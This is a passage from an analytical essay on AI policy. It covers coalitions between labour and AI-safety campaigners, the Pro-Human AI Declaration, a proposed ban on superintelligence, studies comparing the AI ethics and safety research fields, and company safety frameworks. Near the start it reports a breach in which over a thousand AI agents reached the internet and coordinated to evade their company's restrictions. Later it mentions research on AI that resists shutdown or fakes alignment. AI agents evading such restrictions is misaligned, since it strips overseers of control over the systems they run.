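2. If it removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage, it saves society $1 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so it saves only $20 million in expected compensation and has no financial reason to take the precaution.

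After an extinction, of course, nobody could sue.

Incident reporting helps only if someone notices the incident. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has drawn attention to a breach in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day of discovery would have made no difference during those two weeks.

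The design of a reporting system also determines which risks it covers. Florida is developing a form for reporting harm from AI, but the form is aimed at companion apps and would probably not capture a near miss inside a laboratory. The OECD's monitor also records hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. Its entries include *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (OECD, 2026), a news item about a danger that has not yet materialised.

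Human oversight reduces both near-term harms and existential risk only if the overseers have the time and knowledge to disagree with the AI system.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. Someone who loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $40,000 might receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year. This would help a family pay its rent but wouldn't help anyone control an AI system. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect today's hiring software, though it could protect jobs in the long run, because AI that outperformed people at almost everything could also replace them in almost every job.

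### Whether each risk strengthens the case for regulation

Tokson and colleagues, who are law professors, argue that regulators don't have to choose between present and future risks. In their view, laws against present harms make it easier to regulate more advanced AI later, because legislators can amend an existing law more easily than write a new one. A system created to screen models for discrimination before release could later screen for dangerous abilities. Fear of catastrophe, in turn, brings attention, money and the support of people who don't usually care about privacy or discrimination.

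The argument also works in terms of costs and benefits. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents $800 million of present harm, so it isn't worth having on those figures alone. If it also removes a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, it prevents another $1 billion of expected damage a year, and the total benefit of $1.8 billion exceeds the cost. Someone who thought the expected damage from disaster was only half that large would still support the rule, because the total benefit would be $1.3 billion.

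A rule serves both concerns only if it reduces both risks. A testing requirement, for example, would not reduce existential risk if the testers checked only for discrimination. Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think that addressing one category of risk will impede work on the other. This seems right for public opinion, given the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, but less certain for a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors.

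### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel to discuss AI. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives, none of whom had known who else would be there. The Future of Life Institute published the result on 4 March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) has 33 principles in five themes:

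| Theme | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | Off-switches; no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work |
| Protecting the human experience | 7 | Protection of children; testing chatbots for suicide risk; labels on AI-generated content |
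| Human agency and liberty | 6 | Control over personal data; no legal personhood for AI; tools that don't enfeeble their users |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; explanations when AI causes harm |

The Declaration's preamble connects job loss and loss of control through a "race to replace" people, first in creative and caring roles and then in most jobs and decisions. This resembles the argument for gradual disempowerment, so the Declaration offers a shared reason to act on both concerns as well as shared measures. However, its economic content is thin, and its one-sentence principle on shared prosperity does not mention taxes, a basic income or collective bargaining.

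Such brevity probably made it easier to sign. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the largest US union federation) and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader both signed. So did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, safety groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, and Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two of the economists behind the proposals for pro-worker AI.

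By summer the Declaration had more than 900 individual signatures and 313 from organisations, many of them small businesses. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. One of them, Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work before they could become policy.

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely US voters. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, while 9% disagreed. In another question, 80% preferred a vision of AI under human control to one of fast development with few rules. That wording favored the institute's position because it paired human control with protection for children and privacy, which few people oppose. The superintelligence question is better evidence,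 although respondents did not have to give anything up by agreeing.

### A letter about workers and a bill about superintelligence

Later efforts make more specific demands that reflect the coalition's interests. In spring 2026, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO and Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety, among the signers. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names after the letter was delivered.

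The letter is about discrimination, surveillance, privacy and livelihoods, and does not mention extinction. Its signers want federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. That demand gives safety groups a practical reason to sign, because a federal law that blocked state rules could stop a state from regulating workplace surveillance or the most powerful models.

A similar interest had already brought people together in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Coalitions can block a bill more easily than they can write one. The moratorium's opponents, for example, didn't need to agree on what states should do with their powers.

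Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled their own bill on 23 September. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- permanently ban AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place;
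- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- commit the US to seeking similar bans around the world, including through export controls.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits. These include helping to design biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But the definition of superintelligence is broad, and a court that read it literally might apply it to some systems already on sale.

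Although its sponsors are two of the most prominent progressives in Congress, the summary contains no wage insurance, retraining or other help for workers. Sanders had tried a broader approach in March with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* explains that the bill appeals to a coalition because people who oppose a data centre near their homes would get an immediate delay, while campaigners for safety, children and workers would gain bargaining power over the later law.

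The September bill has some support inside the industry, including from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). But it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it divided the Declaration's supporters. Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the Declaration as head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Declaration's prohibition ends if scientists and the public come to accept superintelligence, whereas the bill's ban is permanent, so a person could consistently support one and not the other.

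### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners also have to decide which risk to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

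In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary scale they can rate everything as important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

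Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked them fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. This suggests that people don't reject every warning about mass death, and they may respond better when they can picture the danger.

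Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Seismic also signed the Declaration. The researchers believe the existential danger is real, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. However, the result supports the kind of campaign that Seismic recommends.

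The test has other limits. It ranked messages against each other, so even the winning message might persuade hardly anyone to act. Nobody had to sign a petition. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics. The test also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought the risk of extinction to the attention of a much larger audience.

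The result is compatible with the 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence, because someone can support a ban and still care more about a child's use of chatbots or next month's wages.

### Hidden motives

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with everyday harms and using public concern about them to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A parent might then sign a petition about chatbots without knowing that its organisers are mainly worried about human extinction.

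Whether this is deceptive depends largely on what the petition asks for. If it calls for safety tests that would protect children, the parent gets what she wanted, whatever the organisers' other reasons. If it uses children's safety to justify a limit on the computing power companies can use for training, she may reasonably feel misled. An incompletely theorised agreement lets people have different reasons without requiring them to hide those reasons. The Declaration does well by this standard because every union and church can read its prohibition on superintelligence.

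Secrecy about funding can also backfire. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters think. If they discover that a safety funder organised the protest, they may dismiss it, and then genuine public concern as well. Leicht adds that senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching the links between safety funding and policy advocacy. Campaigners can reduce this danger by naming their funders, though opponents will still use the information against them.

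### Measures that miss the greatest danger

A popular campaign could win a law that does little about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that public pressure might produce only content warnings or age limits on chatbots. Politicians could then claim to have dealt with AI.

Leicht gives the subtler example of a company that stops releasing its most advanced models and uses them only internally. Campaigners might celebrate, but the models could become more dangerous because fewer outsiders can examine them. Sanders's office described a breach at OpenAI that shows why internal systems matter. A law that required tests only before public release could miss a model that helped build its successor but was never released.

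Technical demands can also go out of date. A movement built around stopping at GPT-4's abilities or at a fixed amount of training computation would now be defending limits that companies passed long ago. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths. Campaigners on extinction risk have no comparable measure, which makes it harder to persuade supporters that an old demand has stopped working.

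Workers could lose from a coalition too. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO probably couldn't say clearly what AI policy the federation wanted. Safety groups have more specific demands, so they may gain a law on advanced AI with help from union members who get little in return.

### When interests diverge

On 15 September, Sanders and Bannon appeared on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington. Both wanted tougher rules and attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology altogether, according to Curi (2026) in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

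Other speakers had their own priorities. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers pointed to an agreement with Microsoft on protecting students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, told *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. Such a trade could break up a package.

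People who agree on a pause may also disagree about when to end it. According to Futurism's *Injury to One*, labour leaders joined Sanders in calling for a pause until there are safety nets for displaced workers. A safety researcher would want it to last until people know how to control the systems. If Congress passed generous wage insurance next year, the labour leaders might be satisfied while the researcher was as concerned as before.

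Some of these divisions have already appeared. Merchant said Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". A programmer who attended a joint protest in Britain complained that most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies. In a North Carolina primary, a political committee led by a safety advocate backed Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed her opponent.

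Campaigners may need a common goal to overcome such divisions. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the researcher Cathy Rogers observes that climate campaigners use different tactics but agree on slowing and reversing global heating. AI campaigners have no equivalent shared goal. Leicht draws a similar lesson from Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which united people with many different grievances behind one policy but couldn't easily move them to another cause.

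Leicht prefers narrow groups that represent particular people, such as artists, workers or the young, and cooperate bill by bill. SAG-AFTRA has already worked this way. In 2023 its members went on strike and won control over their digital replicas. The following year the union endorsed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risk that the governor later vetoed. Actors could support that bill without giving up their own campaign, and they kept the protections in their contract when it failed.

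## What research papers show about the two fields

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety seldom discuss each other's work, although campaigners worried about jobs now sometimes share a stage with campaigners worried about extinction. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found that 95.4% do not engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work together more. Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative route to catastrophe, is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, whose papers are in the safety collection.

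### How they chose and scored the papers

The ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at two conferences: 833 from AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and 942 from FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety has no equivalent peer-reviewed conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with the peer-reviewed papers from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They added work from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The added work includes preprints, which researchers release before peer review.

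A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4:

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it | Stays within one field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Mentions it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both, but only in passing or as tools |
| 3 | Discusses its positions as a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
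| 4 | Makes it the central topic | Builds a joint problem definition, method or policy |

Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and 3 and 4 as high. The combinations give four modes of engagement:

- Disengagement (both low): the paper keeps to its own field.
- Compartmentalised coexistence (low engagement, high integration): the paper combines concerns from both fields without discussing the other field's positions. One example used public deliberation to decide how a language model should behave.
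- Radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration): the paper rejects the other field's way of seeing the problem. One ethics paper argues that AI can't be dangerous for working too well unless it works at all, an argument that weakens as AI improves.
- Critical bridging (both high): the paper addresses the disagreements and looks for common problems. Examples include Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper on "near-term" and "long-term", and Stix and Maas's proposal for incompletely theorised agreements.

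The names "disengagement" and "coexistence" are misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper on mislabelled training data can fall into this mode simply because hiring bias is outside its topic. They describe coexistence as lacking real integration, yet a paper needs a high integration score to qualify. Coexisting papers may therefore have more in common with bridging ones than the name suggests.

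### Few papers engage, and ethics papers confront more often

Nineteen papers had no full text online, which left 3,536 to classify:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | About 96% | About 95% | 95.4% |
| Coexistence | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
| Bridging | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Confrontation | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |

Safety papers bridge the two fields more often than ethics papers do, mainly because they mention the other field more often. About 40% of safety papers mention ethics, while 25% of ethics papers mention safety. Among the papers that mention the other field, the bridging rates are nearly the same, at 5.4% for safety and 4.8% for ethics. Ethics papers in this group are still more likely to confront the other field, at 5.5% compared with 0.9% for safety papers.

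This agrees with Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back come from AI ethics. But FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, while safety researchers do much of their arguing on forums such as LessWrong, which the collection leaves out. So six confrontational safety papers are probably a poor guide to how safety researchers talk about AI ethics.

Even the papers that engage with the other field rarely dismiss a particular risk or remedy. A second language model recorded the positions that the 163 papers took on the risks and remedies they discussed. Of these 1,254 positions, 71% were supportive, 26% were supportive with conditions, and 1.4% were opposed. Nobody checked these judgements independently, but they suggest that the dispute is more about priorities than about whether the other side's problems exist.

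The scores are subjective. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked by hand all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found them convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced the revised scores.

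Even a small error rate would greatly change the count of papers in the rare modes. If the model had wrongly labelled 2% of the other 3,364 papers as disengaged, about 67 papers would be missing from the rare modes, and their total would rise from 163 to 230. A random sample of 100 disengaged papers would contain only about two of these errors. The share of disengaged papers would still be 93.5%, so the finding that most papers ignore the other field is much more reliable than any comparison between the rare modes.

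### Shared problems and separate ones

The two fields ignore each other while studying some of the same problems, though they usually ask different questions about them:

| Problem | Typical question in ethics | Typical question in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a rejected applicant understand and challenge the decision? | What is happening inside the model, and can people monitor or control it? |
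| Benchmarks | Do the tests show whether outcomes are fair? | Do the tests reveal weaknesses, misuse and dangerous abilities? |
| Governance | Who is liable when AI causes harm? | Is the system technically reliable throughout its life? |
| Value learning | Whose values should the system follow? | How can it learn what people want from their behaviour or feedback? |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers deal much with facial recognition, appeals against automated decisions, or involving affected communities in design. Only safety papers deal much with agents that try dangerous actions while learning, outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, or AI that improves itself. Safety researchers also do most of the work on reverse-engineering how models work internally.

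The two fields overlap mainly in work on values. About 31% of bridging papers address moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Engineering work has so far stayed largely separate. None of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers address making models robust to attack, compared with 20% of disengaged papers.

That separation can hide faults in safety measures. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Several papers had found that toxicity filters and alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem even though safety measures caused the harm. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race. A safety team that read only its own field's papers could easily miss this defect in its own work.

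### Jobs are a rare subject in both fields

Economic effects have appeared in some safety agendas since 2015, but safety researchers seldom publish on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of 56 specific risks for the safety field, and none concerns labour. Their list of 60 ethics risks has four that do. One of them labelled each paper from its title and abstract, using up to three risks per paper:

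- Algorithmic management and surveillance of workers: 22 uses.
- Abuse of crowdworkers and others who prepare data for AI: 16.
- Job displacement, mass unemployment and wage polarisation: 15.
- Deskilling and over-automation: 9.

Biased automated decisions, by comparison, had 843. Among the remedies, research on labour and crowdwork conditions had 59 uses, but research on displacement and who gains from higher productivity had nine. Silva found a similar pattern. Of 4,226 ethics papers, 58 were mainly about labour and data work, and there was no labour category for safety.

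Hazra and colleagues were therefore right that safety research pays little attention to livelihoods. Ethics research is only a partial exception, because it mostly studies how AI affects working conditions, not whether people will have jobs. Neither study covers economics journals, where most research on automation and employment appears, so the counts don't show that mass unemployment is neglected overall. They are better evidence that researchers neglect questions requiring knowledge of both AI and economics, such as whether job loss weakens human control.

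Among the engaged papers, economic upheaval appears mostly in those that connect the two fields. It comes up in about eight of the 59 bridging papers and only about three of the other 104. Labour exploitation appears in about five of the 32 confrontational papers and one of the bridging papers. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because a researcher can present mass unemployment as a danger to society as a whole, whereas complaints about exploitation are usually directed at the companies building AI.

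Deskilling may be the most important gap, because human-complementary design can preserve oversight only if people keep their skills. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, but the result is still striking because those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone. The paper suggests that researchers prefer harms they can easily identify. A tester can spot an abusive answer immediately, but early loss of skill is hard to detect.

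### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the researchers in the two fields rather than their arguments. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 safety and ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking coauthors.

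In the network, 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same category. That figure may overstate how separate the two communities are, because 51% of authors were in the "mixed" category, meaning that their papers matched keywords from both lists. Many people apparently work on both subjects, even if they usually write with similar colleagues.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. They found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. However, when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels on the same network, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would make them important links between almost any two groups.

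The two fields are modestly separated. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. Pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected within five steps, at 15.0%. Within seven steps, 33.8% of pairs from different fields could reach each other, almost the same as the average of 34.8% for pairs from the same field.

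Both studies find a divide, but it looks wider in what researchers write than in whom they know. Mixed papers make up 9.5% of Roytburg and Miller's collection, about twice the share of papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection that engage with or integrate the other field. Using words from both fields is much easier than answering the other field's arguments. Researchers can also write together for years without discussing extinction or discrimination.

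### Venues, definitions and dates

The choice of conferences probably makes the fields look more different than they are. Silva found that 65.8% of ethics papers appear at general conferences on machine learning and language technology, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from FAccT and AIES. They therefore left out a large body of technical work on fairness and privacy, whose authors may have more in common with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller included the general conferences, which may be one reason they found more overlap.

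The definition of safety matters just as much. Silva defined it narrowly, focusing on misuse and loss of control of highly capable AI, and classified 6.4% of papers in 2025 as safety papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard included fairness and got about 12%. Roytburg and Miller listed "job automation" and "economic displacement" as ethics keywords, so no paper that used those terms could count as purely about safety.

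Even under the narrow definition, few safety papers are directly about catastrophe. Silva found only 28, or 1.3%, on AI control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models or training models to behave well, all of which could also help with present harms. But Silva left out preprints, where safety research often appears first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included them. They used one label, for AI that resists being shut down, 34 times and another, for AI that only pretends to share its trainers' aims, 33 times. Their collection also contains a lot of ordinary engineering. Its most common safety risk was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 uses, and researchers working on such problems have little reason to discuss ethics.

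Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they collected papers up to 9 July 2025. The papers they labelled include some from an AIES conference that October, so they can't have applied the date strictly. Either way, they missed much of a fast-growing field. Silva counted 580 safety papers in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, the first year safety overtook ethics. They also missed any response to the public alarm about extinction in September 2026.

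The fields may have been converging before then. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the titles and abstracts of the two sets of papers had become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers. They caution that part of the reason may be AI writing tools, which make scientific papers sound more alike whatever their subject.

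## How AI companies, non-profits and funders divide their effort

Besides publishing research, an organisation decides whom to hire, what to fund and, if it builds AI, what can stop a release. Its stated mission is a poor guide to these decisions. OpenAI's mission, for example, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity, a goal that covers both job loss and extinction.

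Spending would show how AI companies divide their effort better than publications do, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish budgets or staff numbers that separate economic research from alignment and security. Counting publications is easier but can mislead, because a hundred engineers who protect a model from theft may publish nothing, while two economists can write a widely read report on jobs.

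### Economists and safety researchers inside AI companies

In March 2026 Anthropic combined its Economic Research, Societal Impacts and Frontier Red Team groups into a unit called the Anthropic Institute. The economists who produce the Economic Index therefore share a unit with the Frontier Red Team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Alignment researchers work elsewhere in the company.

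OpenAI keeps the subjects further apart. It hired its first chief economist in 2024 to lead research on AI and the economy. Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has its own programmes on both.

Google DeepMind had alignment researchers for years before it set up a comparable effort in economics. In December 2025 its co-founder Shane Legg advertised for an economist to lead a small team studying the economy after human-level AI.

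Some companies do little work on either near-term harms or existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Whether economic harm can delay a release

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In their 2025 versions, none of the three leading companies' frameworks included job loss or inequality:

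| Company | Dangers covered in 2025 | Main criticisms in the 2026 Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates AI research | Weaker commitments to pause; thresholds without numbers |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | The same kinds of weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misaligned AI | Unclear who can stop a release without the executives' agreement |

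OpenAI's framework comes closest to counting economic harm. Its April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework concerned damage from the capabilities it tracked, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Job losses could reach a similar sum, since five million people displaced by AI from $60,000 jobs would lose $300 billion a year in wages. But lost wages aren't the same as damage to the whole economy, because the firms that stop paying them keep the money.

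Companies have a practical reason to treat job losses differently. If testers find that a model can help design a virus, a delay gives the company time to build filters that block those answers and leave the rest of the product intact. A company can't filter out the ability to do a customer-service job without removing what its customers want to buy. Testers also can't measure unemployment in a laboratory, since it depends on prices, demand and what thousands of employers decide. A six-week delay might therefore postpone job losses by six weeks, or by less if a rival released a similar model.

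This is a reason not to copy the rules for weapons, but companies could still warn governments before a release which occupations the new model is likely to affect, or first release it in a form that encourages people to work with it. A framework could require either step without blocking a release because of a job forecast.

The frameworks have become less binding, even for catastrophic dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary safety rules eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

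### Anthropic's training delay as a test case

The Index used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, and Anthropic did pause on its own that November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

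Anthropic has delayed a model over alignment and security, not economic harm, and it has not announced a comparable delay to protect jobs. The five principles that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes for legislation also omit economic harm: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. His essay is about the most dangerous systems, so it needn't cover employment, and Anthropic's economists publish on that subject elsewhere.

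Anthropic's decisions don't divide neatly between present harms and existential risk. Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Criminals already misuse AI, so the pause shows that a near-term harm can delay a product. Anthropic can reduce misuse with better filters, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for job loss, another near-term harm.

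Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During this wait, the company won't use the model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei sees this as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

The effect of the training delay is uncertain. METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Six weeks at that speed would produce roughly as much progress as 12 weeks did then, so Anthropic gives up more progress by delaying. The faster pace also makes six weeks a short time to solve a difficult alignment problem. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining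 Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. If they stay there, the move could matter more than the delay.

The decision was also voluntary. Anthropic's executives chose a higher standard than the company then met, and they could lower it next time. They could also delay a model over its economic effects without changing any published framework, but nobody has promised to do so, so workers can't rely on it.

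### Non-profits that work on both concerns

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Company heads and independent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton could sign it while disagreeing about the risk's causes and remedies, because it specified neither.

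The same organisation now measures automation through the Remote Labor Index, which it created with the data company Scale AI. The index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and counts how many they complete to a standard that a client would accept. The results are relevant both to freelancers' incomes and to how soon companies could operate without people, so the Center's spending on the test serves both concerns.

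Its magazine also publishes proposals on labour policy. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) argues that people who expect ordinary technological change and people who expect mass displacement may be describing different stages of the same transition. It sets out policies for each stage:

- Near term: wage insurance, retraining, and better systems for paying benefits quickly.
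- Medium term: taxes that depend less on wages, stronger collective bargaining, and support for jobs such as teaching and elderly care.
- Long term: public ownership of shares in AI companies, and free basic services.

The near-term proposals have the best evidence. One American wage-insurance programme raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8% to 17%, and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. But it helped people move into other jobs, so it would do much less if AI could do those jobs too.

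Public ownership is partly an answer to Brynjolfsson's worry that the winners could stop paying compensation. A basic income needs political support every year, whereas shares are property that can grow in value. The shares would be more secure if citizens owned them individually, because a government holding them in a common fund could keep the dividends. AI Frontiers also cites economists who think spreading ownership widely would take several decades. The article is a guest commentary, so it may not represent the Center's own position, but by publishing it the Center shows that it considers labour policy part of its subject.

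At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), some researchers study how workers might cope with losing their jobs to AI, while others study rules for the most capable models. The two groups can share government contacts without having to agree on how unemployment might lead to extinction.

### Separate grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on children's use of chatbots as well as on superintelligence, but its Index grades present harms and existential safety separately. A panel of seven experts graded the nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Future of Life Institute gave the three highest-ranked companies these grades:

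| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Companies with an F, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C | 2 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− | 0 |

On the US scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0, the nine companies average about 1.3 for current harms and 0.4 for existential safety. Anthropic has a similar gap, which its overall grade of C+ doesn't show. Grading the two areas separately therefore helps prevent the dilution that critics of a broad meaning of "safety" fear.

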